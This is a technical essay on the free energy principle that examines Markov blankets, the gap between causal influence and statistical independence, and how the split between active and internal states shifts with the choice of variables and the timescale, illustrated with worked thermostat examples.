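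Friston and colleagues ask in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* whether the talk of inference is only "teleological window-dressing". They ask because variational inference in statistics improves a poor belief by reducing its divergence from the correct one, but in the lemma that divergence is zero by definition all along the most likely path, so there is nothing to improve.

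They reply that the most likely autonomous paths are also the paths of a Bayesian filter, a method engineers use to track something hidden using noisy measurements. This makes the comparison with inference more exact. But autonomous paths include active ones, so the filter describes the muscles as well as the brain, and it gives no reason to think that only the internal states infer. The surroundings can even count as inferring the particle if the labels are swapped.

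The paper also describes the free energy principle, taken on its own, as a mathematical description that experiments cannot refute. In its account, a testable theory begins when a researcher proposes a specific generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how the external states produce what the particle senses. Similarly, calling a change in an active state an action in the ordinary sense requires a further claim about how that change comes about.

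The active state has to at least depend on the internal states. The flow equations allow this dependence but do not require it. In the simple animal whose light-sensitive cell drives a muscle directly, the muscle counts as an active state even though the internal states play no part in moving it. The dependence also has to involve what the internal states represent. A heater wired backwards still depends on the thermostat's voltages, but it warms a room that is already too hot.

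A person who puts on goggles that shift everything to one side will miss a cup the first few times they reach for it. With practice their reaches become accurate again, and when they take the goggles off they miss in the opposite direction for a while. Their movements depend on a relation between reaching and its results that they can relearn when it changes. To plan an action, they would also need to compare possible reaches before making one. An experimenter can test for either ability by changing what a movement leads to and watching whether the movement changes too. A thermostat with a fixed circuit would fail both tests, even though its heater is an active state.

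## Missing influence and statistical independence

Missing influence and statistical independence are different conditions, and a system can have either without the other. The four flow equations describe which states directly influence which. A Markov blanket is a matter of independence, meaning that once we know the boundary states, learning the internal states gives no further information about the outside. Writers on the free energy principle often move from one condition to the other without comment. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, for example, defines the blanket by statistical independence and then concludes that all "influence" of the environment must travel through it.

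Suppose the temperature of a metal casing, s, varies at random and warms both the air outside, η, and a circuit inside, μ:

- s′ = −s + noise
- η′ = −η + s + noise
- μ′ = −μ + s + noise

The air and the circuit do not influence each other. But both warm up and cool down a little later than the casing, so their temperatures depend on its recent temperature. If the casing is at its usual temperature now and the circuit is still warm, the casing was probably warm a short while ago, so the air is probably still warm too. With independent noise of equal strength, the air and circuit temperatures have a correlation of 0.2 at any given casing temperature. The casing's present temperature is therefore not a Markov blanket, even though the casing is the only link between the air and the circuit.

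### Why independence has no direction

In symbols, the blanket condition at a single moment is

p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) p(μ | s, a)

Swapping s and a doesn't change this equation. Sensory and active states together separate the inside from the outside, but the equation doesn't show which of them carries influence inwards and which outwards. Statistical independence therefore doesn't distinguish active states from sensory ones.

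It doesn't settle the line between active and internal states either. If the noise is independent and equally strong in all five of the thermostat's equations, the thermostat has an exact Markov blanket: given the sensor reading and the heater's output, the two voltages reveal nothing more about the room. Now relabel the second voltage as active. If both voltages together reveal nothing more about the room, then by the rules of probability the first still reveals nothing more once we also know the second. The same holds if we relabel the first voltage instead. So all three partitions that satisfy the flow equations also pass the test of independence. (If the room's temperature fluctuates more strongly than the other variables, the thermostat loses its exact blanket, although every arrow stays where it was.)

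### The counterexamples and the reply

Friston's 2013 argument started from missing influences in the flow equations, while some later papers started from statistical independence. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai used linear systems with one variable of each kind and equal noise to prove that neither condition implies the other.

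In one of these systems, every influence that the flow equations permit has a strength of −2/3, and the four forbidden influences are absent. The external and internal states still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active states. When Biehl and colleagues held one coupling strength fixed and varied another, they found independence only at a few isolated values, so the correlation is not peculiar to −2/3.

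Another of their systems shows the reverse, independence without missing influence. The permitted influences have a strength of −1/2, and the forbidden ones have a strength of about −0.08. The internal and external states therefore influence each other directly, but the direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, so the two are independent given the boundary. An observer who looked only at probabilities would find a perfect blanket, but under the flow equations the system has no internal states, because every variable directly influences every other.

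Biehl and colleagues also question why the internal states should count as the ones that encode beliefs. Newer versions of the theory assign a belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket. That state is a function of the sensory and active states, so they already contain whatever it encodes about the outside.

A blanket that held exactly at each moment would also rule out useful memory. A person who shuts their eyes still knows where the cup on the table is. The blanket condition forbids this, because their brain holds information about the cup that is missing from the present state of the boundary, here their eyes and muscles.

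In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied to the critique. They accepted that the two conditions are distinct, and they limited the theory to systems that satisfy both. They then looked for a form of flow that would satisfy both. Their answer depends on solenoidal flow, the part of a flow that circulates among equally probable states, much as a planet circles the sun. In their form, solenoidal flow can couple external states with sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air. It can also couple internal states with active states, as in the nerve circuits that produce the rhythm of breathing. But it cannot couple states in one pair with states in the other.

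This solution has the odd effect of making active states independent of the external states once we know the sensory and internal states, even where the active states directly influence the external ones. The sensory states alone then form a Markov blanket, separating the external states from both the active and internal states. Probability alone would therefore place the muscles in the interior with the brain, and only the direct influences between states distinguish the two.

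If there is no solenoidal flow between any of the four kinds of states, the result is more restrictive still. Biehl and colleagues showed that the states then form a chain:

η ↔ s ↔ a ↔ μ

Active states can affect external states only through sensory states, and sensory states can affect internal states only through active states. Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" still suit such variables. Friston and colleagues treat this chain of influence as a special case that may be common where influences are short-range, as in their drawing of a bacillus. The thermostat fits neither form because its oscillations circulate round the whole ring, but it can still have an exact blanket. The reply mentions such circular loops as an exception.

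### How common blankets are

If the theory applies only to systems that satisfy both conditions, it matters how many do. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined linear systems in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021). In these systems, every variable returns to its usual value at the same rate and has the same amount of noise, and the variables influence each other weakly. They calculated the steady-state probabilities as a power series in the strengths of these influences.

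If we keep only the first power, every system that obeys the flow equations has a blanket. The second power adds a dependence between the external and internal states. With one variable of each kind, their correlation given the boundary is approximately

¼ (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)

Here C_ηs is the strength with which s influences η, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Each product describes a case like the metal casing, where a boundary variable influences both sides. For a blanket, the two products must cancel or both be zero. They are both zero in a circular loop such as the thermostat's, where the sensor does not influence the room and the heater does not influence the voltages. With stronger coupling, higher powers matter too, and Aguilera and colleagues expect even circular loops to generally lose their blankets.

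They conclude that the theory's requirements hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters". They describe this region with an equation, so they do not give a percentage. If we drew all four strengths at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact cancellation would be zero. However, strengths that bring the correlation close to zero are easy to find. When all four are 0.1, the correlation is only about 0.005.

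The theory's restrictions on solenoidal flow exclude more systems. Aguilera and colleagues could remove this flow between all four kinds of states only by making the influence between any two kinds equal in both directions. This produces the same chain that Biehl and colleagues found. Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things are unlikely to have such equal influences, because they depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings, for instance to take in energy and keep their insides different from the outside.

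*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* extends the test to nonlinear systems. It measures conditional mutual information, which is how much information internal and external states carry about each other once the boundary is known. This is zero only when the blanket is exact. One test used networks of six two-valued units with no direct connection between inside and outside, in 10,000 random configurations for each setting. Networks with symmetric couplings settled into equilibrium with exact blankets, while those with asymmetric couplings generally did not, and the dependence between their internal and external states tended to grow as they moved further from equilibrium.

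The other test used two coupled Lorenz systems, with six variables in total. An earlier paper by Friston and others had approximated the system's probabilities with bell curves and found a blanket. A histogram of ten million simulated trajectories showed that the actual system had none. Both results count against assuming that living things have blankets at each moment, since living things are far from equilibrium. But six variables are very few, and supporters of the theory expect larger systems to behave differently.

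### The objection about average flows

Aguilera and colleagues raise another objection that would remain even if blankets were common. The theory's account of inference at a single moment concerns average flows. An average flow is the rate at which a variable changes, averaged over all the occasions when the blanket has a given value. In their reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston, Da Costa and Parr say that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. They compare this to how neuroscientists average many recordings to find the brain's typical response to a stimulus.

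But an average flow can point the wrong way. Aguilera and colleagues give an example with one boundary variable, b, and one variable on one side of it, y:

- y′ = −y + 1.2b + noise
- b′ = −y − b + noise

Without noise, both variables spiral in to zero. When b is 1, the most likely value of y is about 0.05, and y rises at an average rate of about 1.15. But b is falling then, and the most likely value of y given b falls with it, at a rate of about 0.05. The average rate of change of y differs from the rate of change of its most likely value because the average leaves out how b is moving, so it doesn't show that y is diverging from zero.

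The two quantities also diverged in simulations of larger systems. A variable that followed the average flow drifted at random, while the most likely state, which it was supposed to track, did not. Aguilera and colleagues compare the theory's claim with the statement that organisms maximise fitness on average, from which we can predict little about what a particular animal will do next. The objection applies equally to active and internal states.

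### When sparse coupling does give a blanket

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied to Aguilera and colleagues and agreed with them that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket. They then worked out exactly when it does. For linear systems with the form of flow from the 2020 reply, the condition is

Q_ηs H_sμ = 0

Q_ηs is the solenoidal coupling between external and sensory states. H_sμ measures how far sensory and internal states depend on each other statistically once all the other variables are known. With several sensory variables, the left-hand side becomes a sum of products, one for each variable. The sum is zero if no sensory variable is both solenoidally coupled to external states and statistically dependent on internal states. Nonlinear systems need a further restriction, so Heins and Da Costa assume that the solenoidal coupling between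 two variables does not depend on any third variable.

Heins and Da Costa argue that large systems are likely to meet the condition if each variable interacts with only a few others, because most of the products are then zero. If two lists each contain 5 variables chosen at random from 100, the chance that they have no variable in common is about 77%. With 1,000 variables to choose from, it is about 98%. Whether blankets are rare therefore depends on which systems we expect to find in nature, which Heins and Da Costa leave open.

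The argument is weakest at the boundary. Interactions in a cell are local but not randomly placed. A receptor in the membrane touches both the fluid outside and the chemistry inside, so it could appear on both lists. A blanket also has to hold for every pair of external and internal variables, and even if 98% of pairs pass, about two will fail in a system with 100 pairs.

### Blankets over whole paths

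Newer versions of the theory avoid most of these difficulties by applying the blanket to whole paths. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa's doctoral thesis, calls this the proper way to define a boundary. For example, if we know the casing's temperature at every moment of the past hour, we learn nothing more about the air from finding the circuit warm, provided the air and circuit were uncorrelated at the start of the hour. We already know how much heat the casing gave to each, and everything else that affected them was independent noise.

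The same reasoning covers loops. A path is probable if it requires only small fluctuations, and the fluctuation at each moment is the difference between the actual rate of change and the flow. Because the fluctuations are independent, the log-probability of all the paths together is a sum with one part for each kind of state:

ln p(η, s, a, μ) = L_η(η, s, a) + L_s(η, s, a) + L_a(s, a, μ) + L_μ(s, a, μ)

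This leaves out the starting values, which must also be independent given the boundary. No part contains both η and μ, so once the sensory and active paths are fixed, the probability is a function of the external path multiplied by a function of the internal path. The two paths are then independent. The argument needs only the flow equations and independent noise. The coupling can be strong, asymmetric and nonlinear, and the system need not have reached a steady state.

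Describing the system by its paths also allows for memory. The brain of the person with closed eyes holds more information about the cup than their eyes do now, but no more than the complete record of what they have seen and done.

In return, the theory no longer implies independence at single moments. Independence now holds only given a complete record of the boundary, including what happened after the moment of interest, and no organism has such a record. Measurements taken at intervals leave gaps in it, so dependence can return. The thesis connects paths with moments through the "sparse coupling conjecture", according to which a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in sufficiently large and nonlinear systems. Researchers have proved parts of this conjecture. The thesis adds that the conjecture always holds if the noise is smooth enough to describe each variable by its value,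 its rate of change, the rate of change of that rate, and so on. But such a description includes information about a stretch of the path, which is much more than the variables' values at a single moment.

The path version also doesn't change how the flow equations divide active states from internal ones. Independence now follows from those equations, so it isn't separate evidence for one partition over another. If the equations allow us to relabel an internal variable as active, the independence still holds.

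### Leaks and weak blankets

All of this assumes that the forbidden influences are exactly zero, but in a real brain they probably are not. The brain gives off heat, and its electrical currents produce magnetic fields. The heat passes through blood, bone and skin, which can count as part of the boundary. The magnetic fields are harder to reconcile with the assumption, because they pass through the skull almost instantly and magnetoencephalography measures them with sensors outside the head.

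A current whose field changes a sensor's reading counts as active instead of internal, however weak the field, just as it would if an electrode in the neuron recorded it. If every variable in the brain has some small effect outside the brain, all of them are active. The brain then has no internal states, so it is not a particle.

Dalton Sakthivadivel proposed a weaker kind of blanket, the "soft blanket", in 2022. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) describes soft blankets as not completely sealed off from the outside. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket. It is zero for a strict Markov blanket and increases towards a system in which everything is densely coupled. The paper also reports that the probability of finding a soft blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

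A blanket index grades the boundary as a whole, but to separate active from internal states we have to sort individual variables. The obvious way is to set a threshold and ignore any direct influence below it. Suppose that three variables in a person's body directly influence the outside with these invented strengths:

| Variable | Direct influence on the outside |
|---|---|
| Tension in a hand muscle | 1 |
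| Blood flow in the skin of the face | 0.05 |
| Current in a neuron | 0.000001 |

With a threshold of 0.1, only the muscle counts as active. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 adds blushing, and lowering it to zero adds every current in the brain. The flow equations don't determine which threshold to use. The strengths of influence also depend on the units. Measuring the current in milliamperes instead of amperes, for example, divides its influence by 1,000, so the strengths can be compared only after someone chooses a common scale.

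Being active is then a matter of degree, but the distinction can still be useful. In the example, the muscle's influence is a million times stronger than the neuron's, so any threshold between the two gives them different labels. The choice of threshold matters for variables in between, such as facial blood flow, and the theory offers no reason to prefer one threshold over another.

A threshold on statistical dependence would not show which influences are missing. Of the two systems from Biehl and colleagues, the one with no forbidden influences has a correlation of 0.15 across its boundary, while the one with forbidden influences has a correlation of zero. Ranking them by dependence would therefore put them in the wrong order. To find out which variables act directly on the world, we have to measure influence itself, for example by changing one variable and observing the others.

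Even a threshold on direct influence can miss something we would ordinarily call an action. People can learn to move a cursor using electrodes on the scalp, which pick up voltages of a few millionths of a volt. A computer amplifies these signals and moves the cursor. The signals are part of the brain's electrical leakage, so a threshold high enough to exclude the leakage would also exclude them.

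## How the line depends on the choice of variables

Adding one variable to another can create or remove an influence, while changing a variable's units only changes how strong its influence looks. Since the flow equations sort a particle's variables by which influences exist, describing the same device in different variables can change which of them are active.

### Adding a voltage to the heater's output

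In the five-variable thermostat, the room temperature follows η′ = −η + a, the second voltage follows μ2′ = −μ2 + μ1 and the heater's output follows a′ = −a − μ2. Suppose that an engineer describes the thermostat using b = a + μ2 instead of a. The new description contains the same information, because anyone who knows b and μ2 can recover a by subtraction. The equations for the room and the heater become:

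- η′ = −η + b − μ2
- b′ = −b + μ1 − μ2

μ2 now appears in the flow of the room temperature, so it must be active. In the original variables it could be internal, and the convention of keeping the active set as small as possible made it so. The first voltage is now the only internal state, although nothing about the thermostat has changed.

The theory's condition on noise allows the new description. The noise in b includes the noise in μ2, so the two are correlated. But the four flow equations require independent noise only between different kinds of states, and b and μ2 are both active.

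If we add both voltages to the heater's output and use c = a + μ1 + μ2 in place of a, the room temperature follows η′ = −η + c − μ1 − μ2. All the thermostat's variables except the sensor reading now directly influence the room, so none of them can be internal, and the thermostat is not a particle in these variables.

The labels change because direct influence is defined by changing one variable while everything else stays the same, and "everything else" depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the heater's output a is 3 and the voltage μ2 is 1, so b = 4. In the original variables, a is held at 3 when μ2 rises to 2, so the room gets the same amount of heat. In the new variables, b is held at 4. The heater's output must then fall to 2, so the room gets less heat and the voltage appears to influence it directly.

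In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes pointed out that which variables influence which can depend on how we define them. This calculation applies his point to the free energy partition. In one of his examples, A influences B but B does not influence A. If we describe the same system using 2A + B and A + 2B, each of the new variables influences the other. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extended this result to linear structural equation models, a common kind of statistical model of causes. He did not know whether the result holds when the model draws new random errors at every time step, which is closer to the noise in the free energy equations. For the thermostat, we can check whether it holds by substitution.

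### Harmless and harmful changes

Not every change of variables moves the line. These are some examples from the thermostat, each replacing one variable and leaving the other four alone:

| Old variable | New variable | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2a | The new variable is still active |
| μ2 | μ2 + μ1 | The new variable can still be internal |
| μ2 | μ2 + a | The new variable can still be internal |
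| a | a + μ2 | μ2 must be active |
| μ1 | μ1 + s | The new variable must be sensory |

In the flow equations, external and sensory flows may depend on active states but not on internal states. This remains true if we rewrite the active variables in terms of each other, or the internal variables in terms of each other.

Mixing active variables into internal ones is also harmless. With m = μ2 + a, the heater follows a′ = −m and the new variable follows m′ = μ1 + a − 2m. The room still depends only on a, and no external state appears in the flow of m. The noise in m now includes the noise in a, which breaks the requirement that active and internal states have independent noise. But the blanket over paths still holds, because the paths of m and μ2 determine each other once the heater's path is known.

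Mixing internal variables into active ones is harmful because it makes the flow of the outside world depend on an internal variable. That flow depended on the old active variable, which can now be recovered only by using the internal one. Mixing sensory variables into internal ones brings in an external influence instead. If n = μ1 + s, then n′ = −n + s + η, so the room directly influences a variable that is supposed to be internal.

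Under the convention of keeping the active set small, even a harmless change of variables can alter how many variables count as active. Suppose the thermostat has two identical heaters, a1 and a2, and the room follows η′ = −η + a1 + a2. Both heaters are active. We can also describe them by their total output, A = a1 + a2, and the difference between them, D = a1 − a2. Of these, only A appears in the room's flow, so the convention counts D as internal. The active set shrinks from two variables to one, even though both heaters still warm the room. The flow equations also allow D to stay in the active set, so the original partition remains valid, but the partition chosen by the convention depends on how we describe the heaters.

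### The output of a particle

The heat the room receives is the same in all these descriptions. It is written as a in the original variables and b − μ2 in the new ones. We can define a similar quantity, the output, for any particle without first choosing its active and internal variables. Two conditions of the particle have the same output if they make the external and sensory states change at the same rates, whatever the present values of those states. We must still decide beforehand which variables are external and which are sensory.

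When the thermostat's heater is at 3, its output is the same whether its voltages are 1 and 2 or −5 and 7. With two heaters, the output is their total. The output can also contain less detail than the active variables. For example, an electric current heats a wire in proportion to the square of the current, so currents of 2 and −2 amperes are different active states with the same output.

In control theory, engineers commonly describe a system by

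- x′ = Ax + Bu
- y = Cx

where x lists the variables inside the system, u is its input and y is its output. Chetty and Warnick (2014), in *Meanings and Applications of Structure in Networks of Dynamic Systems*, explain that any invertible transformation T gives another description, with TAT⁻¹ in place of A, TB in place of B and CT⁻¹ in place of C. The relation between input and output stays the same. For the thermostat, u is the sensor reading, x is the list (μ1, μ2, a) and y is the heat. C is then (0, 0, 1), and in the new variables (μ1, μ2, b) it is (0, −1, 1). Under the smallest-set convention, the active variables are the ones with a non-zero entry in C, and T changes those entries.

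With one output and n variables that are not sensory, we can choose the variables so that any number of them, from 1 to n, have a non-zero entry. Chetty and Warnick conclude that structure belongs to the model someone writes down, not to the thing it describes. In their example, a moving mass can be described by its position and velocity or by two combinations of them. They also prove that changing only the hidden variables leaves the pattern of influence between the outputs the same.

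The internal states are then whatever variables we choose to describe the rest of the particle. Their number is fixed if we use the output itself as the active variable. The thermostat has three variables besides its sensor reading, and it has one output, so two internal variables remain. But these two could be μ1 and μ2, μ1 and μ2 + a, or many other pairs.

Whether the free energy lemma allows us to attribute a belief to a particle can depend on how we describe the particle's interior. The lemma requires each boundary record to have its own most likely internal path. Suppose that a particle has two internal variables whose most likely paths, given the record, are the sensory path and twice the active path. Every record then has its own pair of most likely internal paths. If we subtract twice the active path from the second variable, which is a harmless change, its most likely path becomes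 zero for every record. Records that differ only in their active paths now share the same most likely internal paths, so the lemma no longer applies.

Some free energy theorists also emphasize the boundary. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) treat two objects as strongly equivalent if the paths of their boundaries have the same statistics. By this standard, a microprocessor could replace the thermostat's voltages without changing what type of object it is, as long as the boundary behaved the same way. They also say that finding a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning" of a system into two interacting parts. Their standard still depends on the choice of variables, because replacing a with b changes which paths belong to the boundary.

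I think this makes acting less dependent on the choice of variables than thinking is. A particle's moment-to-moment effect on its surroundings is the same in every description that keeps the same external and sensory states. But which of its variables describe its thinking depends on the description, unless there is a reason outside the flow equations to prefer one set of variables.

### Whether physics favours some variables

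One reply is that b is not a real property of anything. The voltage is in the circuit and the heater's output is somewhere else, so their sum has no location. Forces and signals act locally, and an engineer can disconnect the heater without touching the circuit. Nobody can directly change μ2 while keeping b constant, because that requires changing the heater's output by exactly the opposite amount at the same instant.

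Spirtes considers this reply using the positions, P₁ and P₂, of two separate particles. Changing 2P₁ + P₂ without changing P₁ + 2P₂ requires moving both particles at once. No reliable mechanism could do this without sending a signal between them faster than light. This seems to show that the positions, not the mixtures, are the right variables.

He gives two objections. First, predictions about the effect of a change do not depend on whether anyone can make that change reliably or on purpose, and real actions often change mixtures of variables. A drug could change total cholesterol without changing the difference between its two kinds. Second, many properties that scientists study do not occupy separate places. For example, IQ and an authoritarian personality belong to the same person, and inflation and gross domestic product belong to the same economy.

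Neither objection rescues b. The engineer can switch off the heater and see that the voltage then has no effect on the room, which is good evidence that a and μ2 describe separate parts. But the evidence comes from how someone built the thermostat, not from its flow equations, and the free energy principle is supposed to cover things nobody built.

Requiring independent noise narrows the choice of variables but does not settle it. Heins and Da Costa assume that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in every other, which excludes b. However, because the noise follows a bell curve, p = (a + μ2)/√2 and q = (a − μ2)/√2 also have independent noise if a and μ2 are equally noisy. In these variables, the room follows η′ = −η + (p + q)/√2, so both p and q must be active. Spirtes notes that linear systems whose noise follows a bell curve always have infinitely many sets of variables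 that pass the corresponding test for causal models.

In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) look for badly defined variables by separating data into statistically independent components. This can help if the noise is not Gaussian, but the free energy literature usually assumes Gaussian noise.

Choosing the simplest description gives the expected answer for the original thermostat, but not when there are two heaters. The original thermostat has five arrows between its variables and the version with b has seven, so the original is simpler. With two heaters, the natural description has seven arrows, while the one using their total and difference has five. Choosing the simpler one would mean replacing two heaters that an engineer can switch on separately with a total and a difference. Choosing variables for the parts that can be changed separately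 gives the expected answer in both cases.

### Choosing variables for a cause

Philosophers of science call this the problem of variable choice. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven criteria that James Woodward proposed in 2016 for causal models. Among other things, Woodward recommends variables for which it is clear what would happen if someone changed them, that someone could in principle change independently of each other, and whose causal relations stay stable when background conditions change.

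"In principle" is too weak to exclude b, because any value of b is compatible with any value of μ2. We have to ask how we can actually change them. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. If we want to know what the voltage itself does to the room, holding b constant is a poor means, because doing so also changes the heater.

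Other philosophers accept that causal claims depend on the variables. Woodward originally defined causes relative to a set of variables, but later removed this restriction from his most general definition. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the earlier view, arguing that the purpose of causal reasoning is to find relationships that people can use to control things. On this view, "the second voltage is active" is incomplete until we say whether the other variable is a or b. This is consistent, but it makes the line between active and internal states a feature of a description, and the free energy literature usually suggests that the line is more than that.

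### Neurons, regions and brain scans

The brain is a harder test than a thermostat because researchers describe it at several levels. Neurons occupy different places, and experimenters can stimulate some of them separately. If one neuron drives a muscle and its neighbour affects only that neuron, the first neuron is active and the neighbour can be internal. The argument from local forces works fairly well at the level of single neurons.

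We can also describe the same pair of neurons by their average firing rate, r, and half the difference between their rates, d. The driving neuron's rate is r + d, so both new variables must be active. If we keep only the average, as studies of whole regions often do, we can't tell what signal the muscle receives. An average of 10 spikes a second could mean that the driving neuron fires at 20 and its neighbour is silent, or the reverse. The muscle receives a strong signal in the first case and none in the second.

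Spirtes raises the same worry about functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Researchers measure thousands of tiny regions of the brain, group them into larger ones and study the causal relations between the groups. He asks whether the groups mix regions that have different functions. Total cholesterol is a similar mixture, because it combines one kind of cholesterol that causes heart attacks with another that prevents them. fMRI also measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. These changes lag a few seconds behind the activity of many thousands of neurons, so the signal mixes activity at different times as well as in different places.

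Researchers who record from many neurons often summarise them with a few hidden variables, which need not have any location. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) presents a method for modelling such recordings in which any invertible transformation of the hidden variables gives a model with the same predictions. The method narrows the choice by assuming that only a few hidden variables are in use at any moment, which leaves only their order and signs arbitrary. But this assumption is statistical, and it could be false of the parts that an experimenter can change separately.

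Experiments can supply some of the missing information. Yuan, Stan and colleagues (2012), in *Minimal realization of the dynamical structure function*, study how to recover a biological network from measurements. If p chemicals are measured, their method requires p experiments, each of which first controls a different measured chemical. Without enough information, they warn, a network with no connections can fit the data as well as a fully connected one. Even with enough information, their method recovers the influences between the measured chemicals but not the network among the hidden ones. The equivalent experiments on a human brain would require controlling billions of neurons one at a time.

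In practice, the choice of variables depends in large part on which instruments are available. Rice calls this the "tyranny of availability" and argues that scientists should be cautious about treating the variables in a successful model as the natural ones. Robert Batterman has argued that physics does identify natural variables for some materials, using a theorem that links how a material responds to a disturbance with how it fluctuates spontaneously. Rice replies that many other sciences have no such theorem.

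The brain's output is easier to identify than its internal states. If the brain is the particle and the muscles are outside it, much of that output consists of nerve signals to the muscles. Two researchers can measure the same signals even if one describes the rest of the brain by neurons, the other uses hidden variables, and they disagree about which of their variables are active.

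## How the line depends on timescale

Choosing variables also means choosing a timescale. A model that follows a thermostat from second to second can leave out variables that settle within a millisecond, and leaving one out can turn an internal state into an active one.

### Removing and adding fast steps

In the thermostat, the second voltage μ2 influences the heater's output a, and the heater warms the room η. Suppose that the heater is a thin wire that responds 100 times faster than everything else:

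a′ = 100(−a − μ2)

Whenever the voltage changes, the heater's output almost immediately reaches the value at which a′ is zero, which is −μ2. As *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) explains, setting a rate of change to zero turns a dynamical equation into an equilibrium equation. If we then write −μ2 in place of a, the heater disappears from the model and the room follows

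η′ = −η − μ2

The second voltage now directly influences the room, so it must be active, and the first voltage is the only internal state. If the second voltage were fast too, we could remove it in the same way. The first voltage would then drive the room, and the thermostat would have no internal states left.

The mixture b = a + μ2 changed the labels too, but one could object that b is not a real property of anything. That objection doesn't work here, because the shorter model uses only the original variables. It is also very accurate. After a disturbance, both models oscillate with a period of about 8.9 time units, and the two periods differ by about 0.1%. (One time unit is how long a slow variable, left alone, takes to lose about 63% of a disturbance.)

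An experiment can still distinguish the models. Changing the voltage changes the room's temperature unless an engineer holds the heater's output fixed. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) credits Weinberger (2023), who builds on Iwasaki and Simon (1994), with the general point that the order of causes in a system can depend on whether someone clamps a variable or lets it reach equilibrium. The shorter model has no heater variable to clamp, so it covers only the case where the heater's output reaches equilibrium.

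Adding a step has the opposite effect. Suppose that a is a nerve signal instead of a heater's output, and that it moves an object η through a muscle m:

- m′ = −m + a
- η′ = −η + m

If the muscle belongs to the agent, it is the active state. The nerve signal can then be internal, and it is internal if the active set is as small as possible. If a model omits the muscle because it responds quickly, the nerve signal is active.

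Every model in the theory leaves out some fast variables. In his 2019 monograph, Friston describes random fluctuations as states that change too fast for their correlations over time to matter. The noise terms in the flow equations therefore partly represent these omitted variables.

### Sampling at intervals

A similar problem arises if we keep every variable but measure them only occasionally. In *Time to Intervene*, Ryan and Hamaker (2021) repeat a classic example in which aspirin has a negligible effect on a headache after 2 minutes, a moderate effect after 30 minutes, a strong effect after 2 hours and no effect after 24 hours. The strength of the influence therefore depends on when we measure it.

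For the thermostat, we can work this out exactly. Take the original heater, which is as slow as the other variables, and ignore the feedback from the room to the sensor. This leaves an open chain:

μ2 → a → η

Now measure all the variables at intervals of Δt. The one-step influence of a variable on the room is how much the next room temperature changes, on average, if that variable is one unit higher now and the others are the same. Leaving out the minus sign for the voltage, the influences are:

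- heater: Δt · e^(−Δt)
- second voltage: (Δt²/2) · e^(−Δt)

The factor e^(−Δt) comes from the decay of each variable. The heater's influence has a factor of Δt because a longer interval gives it more time to warm the room. The voltage has to change the heater first, so its influence has a factor of Δt²/2. The ratio of the voltage's influence to the heater's is therefore Δt/2.

| Interval Δt | Influence of heater | Influence of second voltage | Ratio |
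|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.0045 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |

At short intervals, the heater is clearly the variable that acts on the room. At an interval of 2, the heater and the voltage have equal influence on it, and at 4 the voltage has twice as much as the heater. Restoring the feedback changes the figures in the table by less than 5%. A threshold that ignored weak influences could separate the two variables at an interval of 0.1, but not at 2.

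Feedback also produces apparent influences that are absent from the flow equations. In the full ring, every variable can affect every other one between measurements, so the room appears to influence the voltages directly and the voltages appear to influence the sensor. If we applied the rule strictly to the sampled data, the thermostat would have no internal states.

For any linear system, Ryan and Hamaker calculate the sampled influences as the matrix exponential of the moment-to-moment ones, and the formulas above are a simple case of this. In their invented example, anxiety directly lowers physical discomfort and stress has no direct effect on it. But in half-hourly measurements, both stress and anxiety appear to lower discomfort, and in hourly measurements, both appear to raise it. Ryan and Hamaker conclude that sampled influences are total effects, which include everything that happens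 between measurements. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* gives a medical example in which diet affects the risk of diabetes only through body mass. A study that measures body mass a few times will still find that part of the effect seems to bypass it.

We can't always work back from the samples to the flow. *Neural graphical modelling in continuous-time* (2021) points out that when a system oscillates, several sets of moment-to-moment influences can produce the same sampled influences. Drawing on a 2018 result by Kuiper and Ryan, it adds that we can expect causal conclusions to agree at all intervals only for stable systems with two variables and no oscillation. The thermostat doesn't meet these conditions, because it has five variables and oscillates.

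Recordings of the brain have the same problem. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, studied Granger causality, a common measure of how much one signal's past helps to predict another signal beyond what that other signal's own past predicts. Sampling can create false influences and hide real ones. In their model, the measured influence decays exponentially as the sampling interval grows beyond the delay between cause and effect. They also found "black spots", sampling intervals at which a real influence is almost undetectable, and cases where sampling less often made an influence easier to detect.

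### Blankets over a history

Memory also makes the line depend on timescale, because a brain can hold information about a cup that the eyes and muscles no longer carry. In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) distinguish a time-synchronous blanket, made up of the sensory and active states at one moment, from a time-unrolled blanket, made up of their whole history. They argue that there is rarely a reason to expect a time-synchronous blanket and often a reason not to, whereas a time-unrolled blanket needs only mild assumptions.

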